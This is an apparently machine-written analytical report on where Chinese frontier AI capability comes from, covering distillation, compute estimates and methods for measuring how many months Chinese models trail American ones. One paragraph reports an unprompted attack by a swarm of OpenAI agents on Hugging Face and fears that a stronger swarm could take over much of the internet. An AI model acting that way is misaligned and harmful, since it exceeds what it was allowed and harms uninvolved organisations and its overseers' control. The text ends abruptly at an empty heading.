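# Where China's frontier AI capability comes from: institutions, talent, and foreign algorithms or weights

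## The question, the laboratories and what goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading models, and Chinese laboratories release models of similar measured ability some months later. Few people dispute that order, but there is disagreement about why the Chinese laboratories stay so close behind and why they have not caught up.

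In July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model that rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important tests. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported several competing explanations for China's progress. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of training on the answers of American models, a charge that Beijing rejects as baseless. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, credited K3 mostly to talent, infrastructure and money. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, thought that American limits on chip sales had forced Chinese engineers to be more inventive. These explanations could all be partly right, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

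### The laboratories

Seven developers come up repeatedly in the argument. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and MiniMax are young companies that work almost entirely on AI. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large internet firms with in-house AI teams.

| Laboratory | Owner | Main models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer | V4 series, with V4.1-Flash out by mid-September 2026 | Open |
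| Moonshot AI | Founders and private investors, Alibaba among them | Kimi K3 (July 2026), K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Open for K3 |
| Z.ai | Public company, on the Hong Kong exchange since January 2026 | GLM-5 series | Open |
| Qwen team | Alibaba | Qwen | Open for many models; Alibaba has kept its "Max" versions closed |
| ByteDance | Private company, owner of TikTok | Seed models, which run the Doubao app | Closed at the top; some smaller models open |
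| MiniMax | Public company, on the Hong Kong exchange since January 2026 | M series | Open |
| Tencent | Public company, owner of WeChat | Hunyuan | Open for some models |

The list of models goes out of date quickly. Moonshot followed K3 with K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to a commenter in the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026). These seven are also not the whole field. The phone maker Xiaomi, for example, has an open model family called MiMo.

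Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and train it further. The developer of an open-weight model lets anybody download them. Developers have mixed motives for releasing weights. Graylin told DW that open release brings in the world's programmers as unpaid testers and improvers. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in a blog post translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that he stays at the laboratory because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. Open weights make a model's design visible, but they are of limited help in tracing where its abilities came from, because developers rarely publish the training data that would show whose answers the model learned from.

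### How a developer builds a frontier model

To build a model, a developer first gathers text and computer code, mostly from the internet, removes junk and duplicates, and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the research organisation GovAI, argues that Chinese and American laboratories largely train on the same, mostly Western, internet, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and platforms such as WeChat block other companies' crawlers. Qian therefore doubts the common claim that China's huge population and surveillance system give it an advantage in data.

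Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train or run a model. By a common rule of thumb, the first stage of training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations. Developers also need compute for the experiments they use to plan the final training run, and for serving the finished model to customers.

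Algorithms are the methods that turn data and compute into ability: the layout of the network, the training procedure and the recipe for mixing the data. Better methods reach the same ability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. One place to improve efficiency is attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it, because it needs a lot of compute when texts are long. Analysts cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) think Chinese laboratories have found ways to do parts of it with less compute.

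Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts all the weights slightly to raise the probability of the correct one. After trillions of repetitions the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, but it still only continues text.

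Post-training makes the model useful. The developer first shows the model worked examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker (such as another model or a program that runs the code) scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way write out a reasoning trace, the intermediate text before the final answer. Qian cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67% to 7%. These are an outside firm's figures for two American companies, and Chinese laboratories may divide their chips differently. If the direction is the same in China, worked examples, problem sets and checkers now matter more than raw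 text, and laboratories can buy or copy all three.

Frontier models depend on researchers, who decide which ideas are worth an expensive test and know things that never get published, such as why a training run failed. Some of the best-known people in Chinese AI, including Moonshot's chief executive Yang Zhilin and Tencent's chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu, returned from the United States.

### How foreign work gets in

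Foreign work can enter this process as ideas, model outputs or model weights. These differ in how much work the receiving laboratory still has to do.

An idea from a paper, a blog post or a conversation saves a laboratory from having to find out for itself what works. The laboratory must still write the code, gather the data and pay for the whole training run. Even a product launch without technical details shows competitors that a goal is within reach.

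A developer can save more work through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the original method, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which normally only the teacher's owner can see. An outsider usually has only the teacher's text. It sends the teacher many questions and uses the answers as worked examples in post-training, or has the teacher check the student's answers. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that a developer may legitimately distil its own large model into a cheaper one, and that the dispute is over distilling someone else's model without approval. The developer still needs a capable pre-trained model to use as the student.

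Obtaining weights saves a laboratory the most, because they contain the result of the entire process. A laboratory can lawfully download an open-weight model and build on it, or steal a closed model's weights. It would then need compute only to run and adapt the model, but it would not have learned how to make the next one.

Real cases do not always fit these distinctions. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* prefers the word "drafting", after the way cyclists save effort by riding close behind one another. The term covers efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, as well as buying, at lower prices, practice environments and specialised datasets that those laboratories have already used. Such a dataset is neither a published idea nor a model's output, but the buyer still benefits because another laboratory went first.

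### What counts as a source

An input is a source of Chinese AI progress if progress would slow without it, and the more it would slow, the larger the source. If P is the pace of progress with every input in place and P₋ᵢ is the pace without input i, then input i contributes P − P₋ᵢ. People who say that a Chinese model "comes from" American research, from talent or from chips seldom explain the phrase, but this is the one meaning that can be tested against evidence.

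That number stays vague until the person claiming it specifies exactly what the laboratory loses, what it may use instead, over what period the effect is measured, and whether the laboratory ends up with a longer lag or a slower pace. A team that can no longer query Claude might turn to GPT, an open-weight model or paid human experts. A loss that hurts for six months may hardly be noticeable after three years. A laboratory that falls from seven months behind to fourteen and stays there is again keeping pace with the leader, while one that works at three-quarters of the leader's speed falls another three months behind every year.

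ChinaTalk's article puts China about 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and estimates that the gap would be about 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow closely on American work. The difference of roughly seven months is an estimate of the benefit from all the ways they follow that work, including distillation, so it does not measure the effect of distillation alone.

Contributions in this sense do not add up to 100%, as an invented example shows. Suppose a laboratory gains 12 points a year on some scale of ability, using its own research team and answers from American models. With neither, it would gain 2 points a year just from buying more chips.

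| Points gained per year | With both | Without American answers | Without own research | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs need each other | 12 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| The inputs can replace each other | 12 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

If the inputs depend on each other, for example because the team is good at exploiting the answers but has little else to work on, losing the answers removes 8 of the 12 points (67%) and losing the team removes 9 (75%). The two contributions then sum to 142%. If each input can substitute for the other, losing either one removes 2 points, and the contributions sum to 33%. Losing both removes 10 points in either case.

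Economists can make the shares add up by averaging over the order in which the inputs arrive, a method called the Shapley value. This gives the American answers 4.5 of the 10 points in the first row and 5 in the second. The averaged shares are almost equal, although the laboratory would lose 8 points a year in one case and 2 in the other if the answers were cut off. The averages would therefore mislead anyone deciding whether to cut them off. *America First*, a newsletter essay on slowing AI, proposes a statistic with the same problem, the proportion of any non-American release that depends on the public abilities of American models. This is sensible to want to know, but a policymaker could not use a single proportion to predict what happens when the American models stop coming.

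### Lead and pace

The question gained practical importance in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow, but not halt, the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet. His plan starts by placing outside evaluators inside each company, then has companies in democracies coordinate, and finally seeks an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on safety.

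Under this plan, Amodei writes, slowing down in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian states. If US companies slow by more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them, so a lead of seven months would allow seven months of delay. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which he describes two dangers of being overtaken. The Chinese projects would run the same risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies by military means, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible by restricting chip sales, stopping smuggling and unauthorised distillation, and guarding model weights against theft. Kumari reports that he believes such measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. Anthropic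 competes with Chinese laboratories and has accused them of copying its models, so it stands to gain from several of these policies, which is a reason to check the premises but does not refute the argument.

In her reply, Qian says she asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before they would accept slower progress how far ahead would be far enough. None of them had a clear answer. In practice, she says, the answer seems to be "the larger, the better", a target that can never be met. Chinese models have consistently scored below American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet people still talk of China "catching up" or "winning". Qian attributes this to beliefs about China's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and outputs (commercial success, the popularity of open models, and the spread of AI through the economy). She argues that people mistake ambitions for achievements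 and resources for usable capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and no amount of power makes up for missing chips.

Qian is right that "as large as possible" is no threshold. A defender of Amodei could answer that wanting a larger lead is prudent when nobody knows how quickly it might vanish and losing it would be a catastrophe. But every month spent widening the lead at full speed is a month without the slowdown that Amodei calls urgent. Qian's case is weaker over long periods. She judges each Chinese advantage by whether it could matter during a slowdown, and her answer of "not much" is plausible for talent and electricity over a year or two. Over the three to five years in which Amodei hopes to widen the lead, Chinese laboratories can hire and train many people, and China can obtain more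 chips to run on its electricity.

Both positions also depend on where Chinese progress comes from. Amodei sets his limit as if the Chinese pace were independent of the American one. If Chinese laboratories rely heavily on new American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the United States could delay by more than the length of its lead without falling behind. *America First* raises this possibility as speculation, and ChinaTalk's article argues for a version of it, that if American companies held back each new model for six more months, their followers would lose about six months of fresh material. If Chinese progress comes mainly from domestic research and chips, Amodei's arithmetic holds.

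Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the durable American advantage is in AI compute, where the US has about nine times as much as China. He considers a few months' lead in research minor by comparison, so a slowdown looks acceptable to him. But he also warns that the lead in models is close to illusory if China can erase it overnight by distilling the models, stealing their weights or copying secret methods.

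## How to measure how far Chinese models trail

Amodei's plan requires a figure for the American lead, but those published in autumn 2026 ranged from a gap of 3% to a lag of nine months. Some of this variation comes from new releases, but much of it comes from differences in how the lead is measured. Around the start of December, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 28% below the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, on one index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and 8% below it on another. Measured in time, it was 93 days behind.

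### Percentages, scale points and months

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and a leaderboard averages a model's scores over several benchmarks. The gap between two models is the difference between their scores, in percentage points or as a percentage of the leader's score. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for K3.1 Pro in late November, a gap of 18 points, or 28% of Fable 5.2's score.

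The gap between two models' scores depends on how hard the tests are. It is small when both models score close to 100% on easy tests or near zero on very hard ones, however different the models are. Leaderboards also disagree. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes the report's figure for March, an American lead of 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at 9% in May, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

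A fitted scale is meant to remove the effect of task difficulty. A statistical program uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The resulting scores have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 to all of them would change nothing of substance. Models can therefore be compared only by the difference in their points, not by percentages such as "5% worse".

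A gap in months is how long ago the best American model reached the ability that the best Chinese model has now. This is the easiest figure to compare with a planned delay. But every flaw in the underlying scores also affects the gap, and someone has to decide which releases to match.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI (2026) called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested so far, and estimated that the model was about 8 months behind the frontier. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields, with the same limits on computing effort for every model.

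| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified (repairing code) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
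| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All fields | Estimated ability, in points | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

V4 averages 41% and GPT-5.5 averages 76% across the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, a gap of 35 points. On the other six benchmarks, they average 88% and 92%, a gap of 4 points. Anyone who looked only at those six would find little difference between two models that CAISI places 8 months apart.

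To combine the scores, CAISI used a simple form of item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of exam questions from the same answers. Model i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and its chance of success approaches 100% as its ability rises further. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting each field equally and each benchmark equally within its field. Across the nine benchmarks in the table, the three on which V4 does badly therefore get half of the total weight.

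The formula is easier to read in odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI reports ability in points similar to chess Elo ratings, with 200 points tripling the odds. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4. Under the usual chess convention, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If 200 points exactly triple the odds, they are 12.5 times as high.

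This factor of 14 produces different percentage gaps depending on how often V4 succeeds. If V4 solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time. If V4 solves it half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. But if V4 solves it 95% of the time, GPT-5.5's success rate should be less than five points higher, although the difference in ability is the same.

The single number also doesn't show how much the gap varies between fields. The odds calculated from the average scores are equal for the two models on the PUMaC contest, but about five times as high for GPT-5.5 on the hacking challenges. Averaging over easy and hard tasks accounts for part of the shortfall from 14, because a task that both models always solve, or always fail, doesn't distinguish them. But a statistical model with only one ability parameter cannot represent a laboratory that is level in mathematics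 and far behind in cyber. V4's cyber score is also partly an estimate, since CAISI ran only a sample of the attempts and estimated the rest with the statistical model.

To convert points to months, CAISI fitted one straight line to the leading American models over time and another to the leading Chinese ones, using results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The American line is roughly 8 months ahead. Comparing individual models gives the same result, because V4 performs much like GPT-5, which came out about 8 months earlier. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as V4, so the American frontier gained about 460 points in those 8 months, or 57 a month. At that pace, the 28-point margin of error in V4's score equals only half a month.

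### Why DeepSeek's own tests implied 2 months

DeepSeek's technical report makes V4 look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about 2 months old. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates differ because they rest on different tests. CAISI did not accuse DeepSeek of misreporting its scores, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model correctly. Even in CAISI's results, V4 is marginally ahead of Opus 4.6 on average over the six benchmarks with the small gap. It falls 16 points behind Opus on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report.

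A model can do well on public tests without being equally good at new tasks, because the questions may be in its training data or its developer may have trained it heavily on similar tasks. Held-out benchmarks, such as PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, use questions that are not public, which protects against memorised answers. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. This is close to the pattern CAISI found, and it does not depend on CAISI's choice of tests.

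Developers can also make a model look better by choosing which benchmarks to report. When Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work and none tested cyber skills, long texts or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a brittleness in K3 that suggested "benchmaxxing", or training towards the tests at the expense of general ability.

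The main objection to private tests is that outsiders have to take them on trust. They can't check whether PortBench has faulty tasks or a format that suits American models better, and CAISI had not yet described the benchmark in detail when it published the V4 result. CAISI also has an interest in the answer. Its announcement of its first evaluation of DeepSeek models, in September 2025, included a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, that "American AI dominates". Private tests are not always fully secret, either. ARC-AGI-2's questions are only semi-private, meaning some outside parties may have seen them, and anyone who tests a closed model over the internet normally sends the questions to its owner's servers. CAISI ran V4 on rented machines, which does not expose the questions to DeepSeek.

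In its defence, CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. Other tests, including a few public ones, give it some support. CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking nearly equalled GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, with 89.3% against 89.8%, and beat it on the SMT 2025 mathematics contest. But on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, it scored 40% against 73.5%. Memorised questions cannot explain a low score on a public test, so part of the gap must be a real weakness in long practical tasks. A Chinese official source describes the gap similarly. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

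On this evidence, a 2-month lag fairly describes V4's performance on well-known exams but is too short as a general estimate. The 8-month estimate is sensitive to how CAISI weights its tests, and a reader who cares little about hacking or abstract puzzles could reasonably choose a smaller number.

### Other ways to count the months

The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a fitted scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The formula resembles CAISI's, but its items are whole benchmarks rather than single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. For every day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. With data up to December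 2025, the lag between the two days averaged 7 months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below 4 months.

On 1 December 2025, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the highest Epoch score of any Chinese model, at 145.3 points. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April that year, scored 146.8, more than one point higher, so the lag on 1 December was seven and a half months.

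The result is fragile because the scores of unchanged models can shift from one edition to the next. In the next edition, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had come out on that same 1 December, rose from 144.6 to 146.5 points, while o3 rose only from 146.8 to 147.3. That put V3.2 within one point of both o3 and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released in July. By the same rule, the lag on 1 December would shrink to about four months, the time since GPT-5 was released.

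The measured lag depends just as much on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. When Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones from January to May 2026, it allowed for statistical error by recalculating the scores many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model beat the older closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under this rule, the average lag was four months and 8 ECI points. The lag was six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright.

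Estimates of Kimi K3's lag depend heavily on the index used. On the Artificial Analysis index of July 2026, scaling01 found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Its preliminary ECI score of 155.5 fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Scaling01 trusts the ECI more because agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which also ignores how difficult each test is. Comparing trend lines instead of individual releases lengthened the lag to 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 on the ECI.

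All of these figures measure past lags. A government planning a slowdown would find it more useful to have a forecast of how long Chinese laboratories will take to match today's best American model. Extrapolating from trend lines, Scaling01 projects that Chinese models will reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, by March 2027, a lag of 11 months with a range of about 9 to 14. This lag could be longer than the past ones because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step, but the forecast assumes that Chinese progress continues in a straight line and relies on an estimated score for Mythos.

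*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares open and closed models only on their skill in cyberattacks. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for technically trained beginners to problems for specialists with more than ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

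The institute also let the models loose on simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 successive steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best American model even then. UK AISI considers these results weaker evidence, because it has few such networks, and it cannot tell whether a model stopped for lack of hacking skill or of staying power. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. (Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2 in preliminary cyber tests that UK AISI ran jointly with CAISI.)

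Other measurements also show longer lags on long tasks. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* notes that METR, an American organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, put Kimi K2's limit at 58 minutes in November 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had reached the same level.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, took a simpler approach. According to the Japanese news summary HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), he took the date a developer published a model's weights and looked back for a publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. He used version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index for every model, so that later changes to the tests could not affect the comparison. Most lags were between two and six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier.

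The estimates below describe different models and fields, so no average of the last column would mean anything.

| Source | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's benchmark results, as read by CAISI | April 2026 | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | V4 Pro about 2 months behind |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Fitted scale, five fields, partly private tests | V4 Pro about 8 months behind |
| Epoch AI, China and US | Data to December 2025 | Fitted index, compared day by day | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
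| Epoch AI, open and closed models | January to May 2026 | Fitted index, with allowance for error | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Preliminary ECI score for Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | October 2026 | Percentage gap in performance | About 3% |
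| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | Late November 2026 | Composite index, newest version | 47 points against 65 |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | December 2026 | Fixed index, matched release dates | K3.1 Pro 64 days behind at release |

### What distorts the comparison

Artificial Analysis changed its index's method in the weeks before the late-November scores, and Chinese models fell somewhat further behind on the tests it added, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. Comparing the 18-point gap with a gap from the summer would therefore mix changes in the models with changes in the index. On Raschka's fixed index, K3.1 Pro had 337 points on 3 December and Fable 5.2 had 368, a difference of 8%.

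The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, then drops suddenly. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, with no change in either model. These figures imply that Moonshot published the weights on about 4 November. If the model was already available on 23 October, as a forum commenter said, it was 52 days behind then. Bloomberg Intelligence's record low of 3% followed DeepSeek's September release of V4.1 Flash, and the nine-month estimate came just after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so neither figure shows a trend.

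Many studies compare open models with closed ones and then present the result as a comparison between China and the United States. Most leading Chinese models are open, but so are some American ones. Raschka's list, for example, includes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind. Such studies also leave out closed Chinese models, including Alibaba's best versions.

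Published lags compare only the models that companies have disclosed. American laboratories hold back models for safety or business reasons, and Epoch warns that its figures may therefore understate the gap. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced. Chinese laboratories presumably have unreleased models as well, but no outsider can say how good they are.

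"The United States" in these comparisons often means only OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, the newsletter Interconnects ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, ahead of the best released models from xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware, Google and Meta were both ahead of the Chinese laboratories again.

### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

All the data are consistent for the early period. Chinese models took 14 months to pass GPT-4 on Epoch's index, and the lag then fell well below that. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind since. He gave no method, and both estimates fall outside Epoch's range of 4 to 14 months.

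The accounts disagree about how the gap has changed since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the first strong open reasoning model. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around that release. On Raschka's index, however, R1 was 130 days behind, further than Kimi K3 (95 days) and K3.1 Pro (64 days). *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which matches models on a later Artificial Analysis index, finds the smallest gap with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 2.2 months, down from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. CAISI placed V4 Pro 8 months behind.

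Several other results point to a growing lag during 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and found that open models had not matched OpenAI's o1 after 11 months. Epoch AI calculated that open models lagged by an average of three months on the ECI from January 2023 to October 2025, and the average lag was four months in early 2026. But the average gap rose only from about 7 points to 8, which is too little to establish a trend given that the margin of error around the later figure runs from 7 to 11.

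CAISI's chart supports neither camp. A set of personal notes, *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, describes the chart's two lines as having similar slopes, with China roughly 6 to 9 months behind throughout. If so, Chinese labs are improving about as fast as American ones but not catching up.

Some of the conflict disappears when each field is measured separately. The AI company Doubleword compared open and closed models on 18 sets of Artificial Analysis scores and reports in *Prediction* that the average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months. In coding, the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while in most other fields it rose moderately. An index that includes a lot of coding will therefore show China catching up, while a broader one may not. UK AISI's finding fits this pattern, since cyber work is largely programming. The cyber lag the institute measured fell from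 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. It cautions that the Chinese models in this comparison had matched American models released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen.

Gaps in percentage scores are the weakest evidence for convergence, because they can shrink while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose a Chinese laboratory stays exactly 460 points behind on CAISI's scale while both sides improve. On a task of fixed difficulty, the gap in success rates might be 51 percentage points when the Chinese model is at 10%, and less than five when it has reached 95%. The gap that Bloomberg Intelligence reported fell from 15% to 3% within a year. This could be partly because the tests became too easy, but the news reports do not describe its method in enough detail to tell. If the tests were too easy,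 harder ones would reopen the gap, as may have happened when Artificial Analysis revised its index in the autumn.

The claim that the lag is growing towards nine months is no better supported. Tom's Hardware starts from a September estimate of three to six months by the software organisation Mozilla, and argues that tighter limits on chip access and better defences against distillation could extend the lag to nine. That forecast depends on those measures working. The closest measurement in the article is Epoch's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5, which found a gap of six to seven months, close to Epoch's long-run average for China.

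The evidence suggests that Chinese models' lag in general ability has varied between about four and eight months since 2025, with no reliable trend in either direction. There is good evidence that the lag is shrinking in coding, and fairly good evidence that it was shrinking in cyber up to the American models of early 2026.

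## How much of the lag computing power explains

Chinese laboratories have much less compute than their American rivals, and a laboratory with fewer chips would fall behind under any government. Anyone who blames the lag of four to eight months on Chinese institutions, culture, censorship or a shortage of talent therefore has to show that it is longer than the compute shortage alone would make it.

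### How much compute each side has

Researchers count compute in H100 equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. They divide a chip's rated 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in either.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined.

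| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The best public estimates for China cover the whole country. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips Chinese companies get through every channel and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

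| Channel | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Nick Corvino, working separately for ChinaTalk, started from China's demand for AI and reached nearly the same total. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because his result depends on the share of China's chips that are running at any moment. He put that share at 20%, and each percentage point changes the total by roughly 186,000 H100e.

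The five American developers together use about 6.1 million H100e, more than twice the Chinese total, which also covers surveillance, recommendation systems and ordinary business use. Neither source breaks down the Chinese total by laboratory. If the seven developers introduced earlier shared half of it equally, each would have about 200,000 H100e, a sixth of Anthropic's figure, but ByteDance and Alibaba probably have far more than that and the start-ups less. The gap between the two countries as a whole is similar. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven to one.

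### Where the chips come from

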